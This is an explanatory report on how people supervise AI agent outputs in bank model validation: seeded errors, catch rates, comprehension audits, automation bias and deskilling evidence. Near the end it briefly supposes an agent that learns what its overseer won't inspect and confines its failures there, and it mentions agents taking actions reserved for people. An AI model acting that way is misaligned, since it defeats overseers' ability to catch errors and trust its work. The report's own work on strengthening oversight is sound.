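The agent's draft describes calibration as acceptable and cites the developers' note, which gives a total. The analyst has to trace that total back to the outcome records, because a claim supported only by another claim has no evidence behind it.

An explanation is not a substitute for this. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,626 people who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission test questions. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Some saw its answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that supported the answer.

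Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw an explanation of the AI's chosen answer did better when the AI was right, but they did worse on the beer reviews and the admission questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations seemed to help even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see its mistakes. Overall, people did not do significantly better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence.

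Those experiments used a text classifier that is now old, but in Jain and colleagues' 2025 experiment, a newer AI's verdict and reasoning also misled the fact-checkers when the AI was wrong.

Explanations can help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people stop blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if an explanation makes checking easier or more worthwhile. A team should therefore ask its agent for a table of defaults by segment, with links to the records, rather than a paragraph on why calibration is acceptable.

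It also helps if the agent lists its assumptions. Gu and colleagues observed that analysts noticed errors faster when the AI stated how it had interpreted the data. In one task, it stated the assumption that a column headed "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year, which analysts could see was wrong.

Evidence of an error helps only if the reviewer looks at it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.4 of them on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.9 of them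 on average.

They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Telling reviewers that an agent makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough. A review form can require them to copy the key figure from the original record and say where they found it, which they can't honestly do without opening the record.

### Recomputing the right figure

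A figure is decisive if changing it would change the conclusion. In the scorecard, the decisive figure is the number of actual defaults in segment B. The analyst should count these from the outcome records rather than the table the agent cleaned, because the cleaning may have removed some.

Recomputing a result is an independent check only if the analyst starts from the question. Several of the analysts in Gu and colleagues' study repeated the AI's operations on the data and compared the results. This can show that the AI's description of its work is accurate, but someone who repeats its steps on the November returns will also count units instead of products. An analyst who starts with "How many different products came back?" is more likely to get a different answer, which would reveal the error.

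Checking one figure is a compromise between redoing the analysis and trusting it. The analyst should choose the figure, because an agent may offer those that are easiest to get right.

### The case that would break the conclusion

To choose a test, the analyst considers how the claim could be false and looks where the error would show. Calibration is most likely to fail in segments that the developers had little data on, that have grown quickly, or whose customers have changed since the developers built the model. The analyst checks those segments first, starting with segment B if it is a new product.

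Three analysts in Gu and colleagues' study found errors by using knowledge from outside the AI's answer, and none needed advanced statistics. One noticed that a list of the best-rated Nivea products left out the brand "Nivea Men". Another thought that 2,800 flights in a day sounded like too many, and a third knew that *Jurassic World* was not a Bollywood film.

A check can also pass for the wrong reason. In another task, the AI calculated percentages in the wrong direction, so each row of a table added up to 100 when each column should have. The table would seem correct to a reviewer who added up a row, although adding up a column would expose the error. Gu and colleagues advise analysts to use several kinds of quick check, because reasonable-looking patterns can hide faults in the data.

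### What is missing

Omissions are harder to find than wrong figures because nothing on the page draws attention to them. The scorecard's district study, for example, looks complete to anyone who doesn't know what such a study should contain.

Warning people about automation bias doesn't seem to solve it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that training people about it made them less likely to follow an automated aid's wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events the aid hadn't reported.

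A list that the analyst prepares before reading the draft is more promising, although that experiment did not test one. For calibration, the list might include every segment, the dates the outcomes cover, the number of records removed in cleaning and the borrowers who left before the end of the period. The analyst then looks for each item in the draft instead of judging whether the draft seems complete. The list should come from the bank's standards and past validations, because an agent that overlooks something in its analysis may well leave it off a list it writes.

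### Recording the grounds

The record for segment B can be short: "Expected 11–29 defaults. Outcome records show 45 against 20 predicted. The developers' claim holds only for the total. Rejected; developers to explain or recalibrate." The reviewer should also note which file the figures came from. When they accept an output, they should record the case they tested and any omissions they decided to tolerate.

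Reviewers should record each check as they make it. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, airline pilots describing their decisions in simulated flights were likely to "remember" signals they would have expected but that had not appeared. An analyst who fills in the form at the end of the day could similarly record checks they never made, mistakenly believing they had made them.

The same study gives little evidence that requiring a justification makes people more careful. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. The more dependable benefit of a written record is that a colleague can repeat the check.

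### Turning the finding into a permanent test

Once an analyst has found the fault in segment B, the fixed workflow should check for it on every run, as in Ahmadi Achachlouei's round of fold-back. The check could compare the sum of the predicted probabilities in each segment with the number of defaults, and prevent calibration from being reported as acceptable while any segment fails.

The bank has to choose how large a gap counts as a failure. With 20 segments and a limit of two standard deviations, chance alone would cause about one false alarm per run. Raising the limit to three would cut that to about one every 18 runs, and B would still fail by a wide margin.

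Ahmadi Achachlouei's case gives a tolerance of 0.05. If this means a gap of five percentage points between the predicted and actual default rates, segment B's 25 extra defaults fail the test only if the segment has fewer than 500 borrowers, because 25/500 = 0.05. But a test based only on standard deviations is too strict for very large segments. With 10,000 predicted defaults, 10,300 actual ones would reach the limit of three standard deviations, although the model is only 3% out. The bank could therefore fail a segment only when the gap is large by both standards, such as three standard deviations and 10% of the predicted number.

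For very small segments, the test should pool several years of data, because if the model predicts two defaults, the actual count has to reach seven before it exceeds the limit.

The team also has to check that the test can fail. An early version of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test set passed all 41 of its own checks even though the program comparing the two scoring systems never ran the one it was supposed to test. The team can guard against this by running the new test on the original data, where segment B must fail, and then on a copy with 20 defaults in B, where B must pass.

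The test covers only the segments on its list, so it would miss a fault among new customers if their defaults were spread over all four segments. Once a program checks every segment, the analyst should use step 4 to look for another way the claim could be false.

### Does a second reviewer help?

A second reviewer is useful only if they catch errors that the first misses. Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that the crews were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid failed to report, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions when other information contradicted them.

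Validators have more time to disagree with each other than the people in this flight task did. But two analysts who read the same draft have the same reason to overlook segment B, and each may assume that the other has opened the records. A second reviewer may therefore double the work of a review without catching many more errors.

Giving the second analyst different information or a different job would probably work better. They could receive the question and the outcome records but not the draft, then compare their answer with the first analyst's. Or one analyst could trace and recompute the claims while the other looks only for what is missing. No experiment like Skitka and colleagues' directly supports either arrangement, so a bank should try it on a few validations before requiring it everywhere.

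### How people review when nobody gives them a procedure

Without guidance, people tend to start with the agent's method. In 41 of the 52 reviews that Gu and colleagues observed, analysts began by asking what the AI had done. Many focused on the data only after something had made them suspicious. In 17 of the 31 cases where they had noticed a problem but not yet confirmed it, they then focused on the data.

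That order is risky for segment B because the agent's method contains no visible mistake. Comparing total predictions with total defaults is normal, and the agent did the sum correctly. An analyst who waits for a suspicious step before opening the data may never open it. However, the study doesn't show that starting with the data catches more errors. Its participants were also probably more alert than usual, because the practice task had contained a deliberate error.

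Developers who supervise agents have found quicker ways to review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The interviews revealed four shortcuts, each of which has a likely equivalent in validation:

| Developers' shortcut | What a validator might do | How segment B gets through |
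|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Approve the draft because the plan included calibration | The agent compared only the totals |
| Treat passed tests as proof that the code is right | Approve because every automatic test passed | No test covered segments |
| Glance over the output | See a calibration section with a table | The table shows only totals |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Accept its account of a product they don't know | They can't tell which segment is risky |

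One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". Another developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary because there is more output than anyone can read. Some developers also tried to make the shortcuts safer. They agreed on detailed plans with the agent, gave it small tasks that they could test separately, and reviewed the tests more closely than the code. One developer still read and approved every line of any code that a larger system depended on.

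A passed test is good evidence if a person has checked that the test covers the risk and can fail. An approved plan is weaker evidence because it shows only what the agent planned to do. A program can strengthen that evidence by comparing the plan with the agent's log and listing any planned tests that have no result.

### What the procedure costs

The most obvious drawback of the six steps is the time they take. Suppose they add an hour to a review, at $150, and raise the catch rate from 60% to 80%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real gain. If an uncaught error costs $20,000, the extra hour is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 150 / (0.2 × 20,000) = 3.75%. That is three times the 1.25% threshold for an ordinary review, so the full procedure suits only some of the outputs that deserve a reviewer. For the others, the analyst can keep step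 4, asking which borrowers would make the claim false, because it takes little time and is the step that exposes segment B.

Corrections add to review time. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review all the code again whenever an agent fixed something, because the agent might have changed other parts too. A program that lists every difference between two drafts lets the analyst repeat the review steps only for claims that changed or that depend on changed figures.

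Reviewers may also dislike the procedure. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the system's complexity at 2.95 out of 5 with forcing functions and 2.64 without them. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do with it when the AI was wrong. A bank that picks the review software its analysts prefer could therefore end up with the version that lets the most errors through. But it can't ignore their complaints, because *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

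Finally, reviewers can start going through the steps without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether forcing functions still work after a year of daily use. Bainbridge's point that operators can write down numbers without noticing them also applies to review forms. An analyst might copy last quarter's expected range, set a range so wide that any result fits, or fill in the range after reading the draft.

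Software can prevent the last of these by keeping the draft closed until the analyst has saved a range. The other two are harder to stop, because only the analyst knows how much thought went into the numbers. It helps to ask for ranges only on outputs where the answer is in doubt. If analysts test the same case every quarter, a program should run that test instead, so that the form includes only checks that still need thought.

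## How to measure whether the supervision works

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is usually the easiest figure for a manager to get. A rate of 2% can come from two very different reviewers:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs among them | 20 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% |
| Outputs overridden | 20 | 20 |
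| Errors left in | 0 | 180 |

The override rate depends on three unknown quantities: the share of outputs that are wrong (p), the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches (the catch rate, d) and the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides (f).

Override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Another reviewer could have the same 2% override rate after overturning 20 correct outputs and missing every error. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, as with the radiologists who came to reject fewer of their AI's findings.

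Counting changes can also miss errors that reviewers noticed. In the *EduPanel* experiment, experts objected to planted errors far more often than to correct ratings, but they revised their own ratings almost equally often, 21% of the time for planted errors and 17% for correct ratings.

Review time is informative only when it is very short. Nobody can check a 40-page validation in 30 seconds, but an hour may mean careful reading, a confusing draft or an interruption. Sign-off counts measure only whether people finished the queue. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor measure, because the programmers who missed silent defects were nearly as sure of their work as those who fixed them.

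Surveys of trust have a similar weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and argues that neither trust nor agreement with the AI shows whether that reliance is appropriate. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it, or often agree with it only because it is often right.

### Separate measures for right and wrong outputs

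A team needs at least two rates:

Catch rate = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs reviewed

Acceptance rate = right outputs accepted / right outputs reviewed

Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting correct ones. An evaluation should measure how often each happens, because a reviewer can avoid all over-reliance by rejecting everything, or all under-reliance by accepting everything.

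The two rates together also show whether a change to the review process helped. Suppose that after a training course, reviewers catch 70% of errors instead of 50%, but wrongly flag 13% of correct outputs instead of 5%. Their sensitivity (d′) is about 1.65 both before and after, so the course made them more suspicious but no better at recognising errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems as overseers, warns that a single accuracy score can't separate these two effects, which call for opposite responses.

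Even these rates don't explain why a reviewer accepted a wrong output. They may have given way to the agent, or they may have reached the same wrong answer themselves. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations, describes two ratios that use the person's answer before they saw the AI's:

Relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer when the AI was wrong / all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

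Relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's right answer / all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 wrong outputs. Their first answer is right in 12 cases, and they keep it in 9 of those. In the other 8 cases, their first answer is wrong and they approve the agent's answer. Their catch rate is only 45% (9 of 20), but their relative self-reliance is 75% (9 of 12). Of the 11 misses, 3 came from deferring to the agent and 8 from not knowing the answer, so this analyst needs better evidence or more knowledge of the subject, not a warning about automation bias. The expected ranges that analysts write down before opening a draft can serve as first answers.

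Published values of these measures are a poor benchmark for validators, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

### False weapons in airport baggage

To calculate either rate, a team has to know which outputs are wrong. Airports have a similar problem, because real bombs are so rare that nobody can judge a baggage screener by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots the added item and gives them feedback. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

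The false threats are also meant to keep screeners alert by making targets less rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Airports need false threats because real ones are rare, but that also makes it harder to establish that the false threats help screeners find real ones.

The hit rates look good but are probably too high. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied a European airport where screeners spotted 88% of the false threats. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, deliberately over-representing those that had been missed. After adjusting for this, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through other objects or lay at an odd angle. Others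 were where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the hit rate useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on false threats also do better on a certification test. For a bank, this suggests that seeded errors are more reliable for ranking reviewers or review methods than for estimating how many real errors get through.

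The tests themselves can fail, as they did at some US airports. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that nearly 14% of airports sent the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) no results from threat image projection in 2013. One reason was that the software didn't work on some new X-ray machines, so airports had switched the tests off for long periods. According to the GAO, the TSA later acted on the report's recommendation to collect the missing results.

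The TSA also tests screeners by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. When an outside contractor ran these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had with local testers. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and officials at 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted said they had difficulty finding anonymous testers. Secrecy would be even harder in a validation team of ten people, so somebody outside the team should run its tests.

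Office work has fewer precedents. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI developers use seeded flaws. They note that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. They found that outsiders had tested the AI monitors at two AI companies with seeded flaws, but that nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

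### Planting errors in an analysis

The best source of realistic errors is the team's own record of real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted five kinds of error in financial briefs that an AI reviewer then checked: figures from the wrong period, year-to-date figures, another company's figures, transposed digits and ratios with the wrong numerator. The same list would suit human validators. A bank should add omissions, for example by deleting the table of defaults by segment and leaving the conclusion in place.

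A planted error has to be consistent with the rest of the draft. If someone changes the number of defaults in segment B from 45 to 25, they also have to change the total, the chart and the sentence that mentions the number. Otherwise reviewers will catch an inconsistency that a real silent error would not have.

Experts in the EduPanel experiment also caught larger errors more often: 29% of planted errors two points away from the right rating, 41% of those three points away and 55% of those four points away. A team could therefore raise or lower its catch rate by choosing easier or harder errors. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how his 100 planted errors compare with the errors in real papers. A bank can't fully solve this problem either, but it can report catch rates by type and size of error instead of one overall figure.

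An instruction to be discreet is not enough to hide the planted errors. Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote automatic checks for wording that gives away the answer in the scorecard cases, but three reworded clues got past all of them, including a change log that mentioned a "superseded parameter table". Somebody who doesn't know where the errors are should read the draft and try to guess where they are from its wording and format alone. Reviewers should know that the bank plants errors, but not when or where. Testing will still affect their behaviour somewhat because, as Pistillo and colleagues observe, people behave differently when they suspect a test.

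Seeding also makes errors more common, which can itself raise the catch rate. Adding 20 errors to the invented bank's 1,000 outputs would raise the error rate from 5% to almost 7%. For the reviewer described earlier, who has a d′ of 2 and tries to be right as often as possible, the catch rate would rise from 32% to about 38%. This improvement is real while the seeding lasts, but the bank shouldn't expect it to continue if the seeding stops.

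To make sure planted errors are removed safely, someone outside the review team should keep a list of every error and the original text. Reviewers should work on a copy. A program then restores the original text and blocks the release until every planted error is gone. Someone must also review the restored passages, since the reviewer saw only the altered versions. Nobody should plant an error in a system that makes live lending decisions.

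Reviewers will learn to spot the types of error that the bank plants most often. The TSA replaces images that nearly everyone recognises, and reassesses those that people often miss in case they are unrealistically difficult. A validation team can do the same, and can also reserve some types of error for testing, never giving reviewers feedback on them. If reviewers catch 80% of the familiar types of error but only 40% of the reserved types, they have mostly learned to recognise the familiar types rather than to find errors in general. Tests of reviewers can also follow two of Ahmadi Achachlouei's rules for testing agents, which are to include decoys and to count a missing review as a miss.

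Seeding can also test the people who make the final decision. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals and recording how often the approver rejects them. A bank, for example, could plant a well-written recommendation to waive the test of calibration by segment.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Small tests give imprecise results. If an analyst catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. At a true rate of 36%, the analyst would catch 12 or more only 2.5% of the time, and at 81% they would catch 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. More seeded errors narrow the interval, but slowly:

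| Errors caught | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36–81% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45–74% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50–70% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53–67% |

Twenty errors per analyst are too few to rank individuals, since the difference between catching 12 and catching 16 could easily be chance. Five analysts with 20 errors each give a reasonable estimate for the team if the errors differ. If all five receive the same 20, the result depends heavily on which errors the bank chose.

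A perfect score also needs careful interpretation. If the true failure rate is q and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, known as the one-sided 95% upper bound:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ahmadi Achachlouei uses this formula to judge how much a clean test of an agent proves, and it applies equally to a reviewer who misses nothing:

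| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With 20 seeded errors a quarter, reviewers would have to catch every one for almost four years to show that they miss no more than 1% of errors. Human review is therefore the wrong safeguard against anything that must almost never happen, which is another reason to enforce an agent's limits with technical controls.

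The trials also have to be independent. If twelve trials repeat the fault at 0.8, moved to a different bin edge each time, they mostly test whether the reviewer knows about bin edges. Ahmadi Achachlouei treats such variants as one cluster, not as separate trials.

### Repeat reviews and later outcomes

Blind repeat review tests supervision on real errors. A second analyst reviews some of the same outputs without knowing the first analyst's verdict, and someone then investigates every output that either analyst flagged.

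Simple agreement is misleading here because most outputs are right. If two analysts each flag 50 of 1,000 outputs and have only 10 in common, they still agree on 920, or 92%. Two people flagging 5% at random would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's planned pilot, a κ below 0.60 for any type of judgement would count as a failure.

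The overlap between the errors two reviewers find can also give a rough catch rate. In an invented example, two analysts review the same 300 outputs. The first finds 9 real errors, including 6 of the 8 that the second finds. This suggests that the first analyst's catch rate is 6 / 8 = 75% and that the sample contains 9 / 0.75 = 12 errors. But if both analysts tend to miss the same errors, the total is higher and the catch rate lower. If the sample contained 15 errors, for instance, the first analyst would have caught only 60% of them.

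Later outcomes can reveal errors that every reviewer missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company records what kind of review each AI output received, how much AI helped with the review, and whether any defect was found during the review, after it but before use, or after use. For a bank, later evidence could come from internal audit, complaints, corrected reports or actual defaults.

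These records overstate the catch rate because some errors never come to light. If reviewers find 24 errors and 6 more emerge later, they seem to have caught 80%. If another 10 remain hidden, they actually caught 60%. Outcomes also take time to emerge, and the bank may have replaced the agent by then. The records are most useful for finding new kinds of error to plant.

### Testing whether people understand the work

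A team can have a good catch rate and still not understand the analysis well enough to defend it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes that AI companies test this understanding directly. An independent auditor picks a piece of work that people produced with AI, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and studies it. The people responsible learn about the audit only when the auditor schedules a meeting with them, so they don't have time to learn what they should already know.

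The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed along the way. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The proposal requires them, as a group, to understand the design, the software and the process deeply and to know the results well. They don't have to explain the internal workings of a neural network that even experts don't understand. For each important aspect, at least one contributor must be able to answer questions.

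The auditor gives one of three grades:

- A pass means that the group showed adequate understanding of everything examined.
- A conditional pass sets a deadline for fixing a gap in a less important area.
- A failure pauses the release of anything that depends on the work until the group has closed the gap.

If 25% of work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A unit whose work fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release work. Contributors can appeal, and managers are not allowed to punish individuals for a failure.

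Nobody has carried out such an audit. The proposal's only new evidence comes from public code at 224 organisations, where Bodkin and colleagues compared early 2024 with late 2025 and the first half of 2026. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of the 2024 rate on changes with visible signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Regular contributors also submitted more code, with a median increase of 183%.

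This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, but it doesn't measure how well they understand the code. People may comment less because the code is more repetitive or because they discuss it elsewhere. The share of changes that received any human review stayed at about 80% where there was no sign of AI. It was typically 8 percentage points lower where there were signs of AI, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

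Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to study their work more closely if it might be audited. The study of airline pilots described earlier gives some reason to doubt this, because making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors.

The proposed pilot would include at least 22 audits and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. At $150 an hour, each audit would cost about $7,800. If the pilot found no gaps in staff's understanding of their work, nobody could tell whether there were none or the audits were too weak to expose them.

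A bank could try a shorter version on a few important validations by asking the analyst to explain, without the agent's help, which segments they checked and what would have changed their conclusion. A fluent answer doesn't prove the analysis is right, so these conversations can't replace seeded errors.

### Turning results into decisions

The bank should set its limits before it sees the results, and use the less favourable end of the confidence interval. In the earlier example, an agent saves $600 per output after checking, and 5% of its outputs are wrong. If an undetected error costs $20,000 and reviewers catch 60% of errors, the expected loss per output is 0.05 × 0.4 × $20,000 = $400. This is less than the saving, so the agent is worth keeping. But if the 60% comes from catching 12 errors out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 36%, and the loss would then be $640, which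 is more than the agent saves. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the lower end is 50% and the loss is $500, so the bank can keep the agent with more confidence.

Reducing review requires evidence about the outputs. When a random sample of n outputs turns up no errors, and a false alarm costs nothing, the bank can stop routine review of that type if:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) < cost of a review / cost of an uncaught error

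The catch rate cancels out of this rule. Reviewers who miss more errors make a clean sample weaker evidence, but they also reduce the value of routine review by the same proportion. If a review costs $150, a clean sample of 50 is enough for errors that cost $2,000, because 5.8% is less than 7.5% ($150/$2,000). Errors that cost $20,000 require a clean sample of about 400.

A low number of interventions is not enough to justify removing a checkpoint. A bank may still need the checkpoint for audit or accountability, according to the letter in The Business Times. Results apply only to the type of output and version of the agent that the bank tested.

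| Result | Decision | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A large enough random sample of one type of output contains no errors | Less review | Let that type pass, but keep sampling it |
| Samples of unreviewed outputs contain costly errors, and reviewers catch most seeded errors of that type | More review | Route more of that type to reviewers |
| Reviewers miss many seeded errors and seldom flag right outputs | Redesign | Change incentives so that a miss costs reviewers more than a false alarm |
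| Reviewers miss many seeded errors and flag many right outputs | Redesign | Give them better evidence, or have a program do the check |
| Reviewers catch familiar seeded errors but miss new types | Redesign | Vary the errors and don't rely on the overall catch rate |
| Nobody responsible can explain the analysis without the agent | More review | Hold the release until an analyst has worked through the decisive parts |
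| Expected losses still exceed the agent's savings after a redesign | Withdrawal | Return the step to the fixed workflow and the analysts |
| The agent takes an action reserved for people | Withdrawal | Stop it at once, and test the technical limits before any return |
| The interval is too wide to decide | No change yet | Keep the current level of review and collect more results |

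## How to keep reviewers skilled and their workload manageable

A team that passes every test of its supervision this year can fail the same tests in three years, because two problems can build up too slowly to notice in any single month. Reviewers who stop doing analysis by hand may lose the skill to judge it, and new analysts may never gain that skill. Agents may also produce more work each quarter for the same number of reviewers to check.

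### Experienced doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting such growths in late 2021. The date of each examination then determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

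Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of these examinations (145 of 648), down from 28.4% (226 of 795). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, counting those done with and without AI, rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 after. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but the later patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,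 adds that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find.

With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had the AI, though the difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, such tools have raised detection by about 8 percentage points. The low rate may mean that the AI only partly made up for the doctors' loss of skill, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

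It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or just looked less carefully. To discount other trends over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. But the same argument makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas. They may have got used to a tool that pointed things out, which would be closer to complacency and easier to reverse.

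Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI tool, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Phase | Six experienced doctors | Seven inexperienced doctors |
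|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| After AI | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one is still possible.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and may never have relied on it much.

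*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. That is enough reason for a bank to measure how well its experts work unaided, but not to assume that their skills will decline. Validation also depends more on reasoning and less on spotting things on a screen than the work in that study, and reasoning may fade at a different rate.

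### Juniors who never learn to do the work

An expert's unaided work can be compared with their work before AI, but a junior who has always used AI has no such baseline. Better results with AI can also hide a junior's lack of progress. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found far more polyps with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were about the same as at the start, when they might have been expected to improve over the roughly 17 months between. The trial can't show whether the AI held them back, because it had no group that trained without AI, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

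Other studies of trainee doctors don't settle the question. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and confirms that AI helps trainees while they use it. It identifies the effect on their later work without AI as the priority for research. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures, but it is a retrospective study of only six doctors.

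The strongest evidence comes from programming. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers learning a new library. Using AI impaired their understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and didn't save them significant time on average. Random assignment makes it much clearer than in the colonoscopy studies that AI caused the difference. But the experiments tested learning one new tool, so they are weaker evidence about how expertise develops over a career. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people who relied on language models to write essays remembered less of them, though this may show only that people remember less of what they didn't write.

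These results matter more for supervision than slower typing would, because a reviewer's job is to read code and find faults in it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with coding agents, beginners resolved far fewer silent defects than advanced programmers. A bank whose juniors never get past the beginner's level could therefore catch a much smaller share of defects as its experts retire, even if no expert loses any skill.

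Experts need enough practice to maintain their skills, and a bank can check whether they are doing so by comparing their unaided work over time. Before juniors supervise any validations, they need to do whole ones by hand and pass a test without the agent, because good work produced with the agent isn't evidence that they are ready.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who oversees an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider other explanations and build knowledge. Oversight requires these skills, so the person gets worse at it and starts to approve whatever reads well. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it learns to produce work that is easier to approve, and people examine it even less. An agent that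 can predict what its overseer won't inspect could also confine its failures to those parts of the work.

The evidence for these steps varies a great deal:

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who use AI get worse at working without it | One study found a drop, and one found no lasting change |
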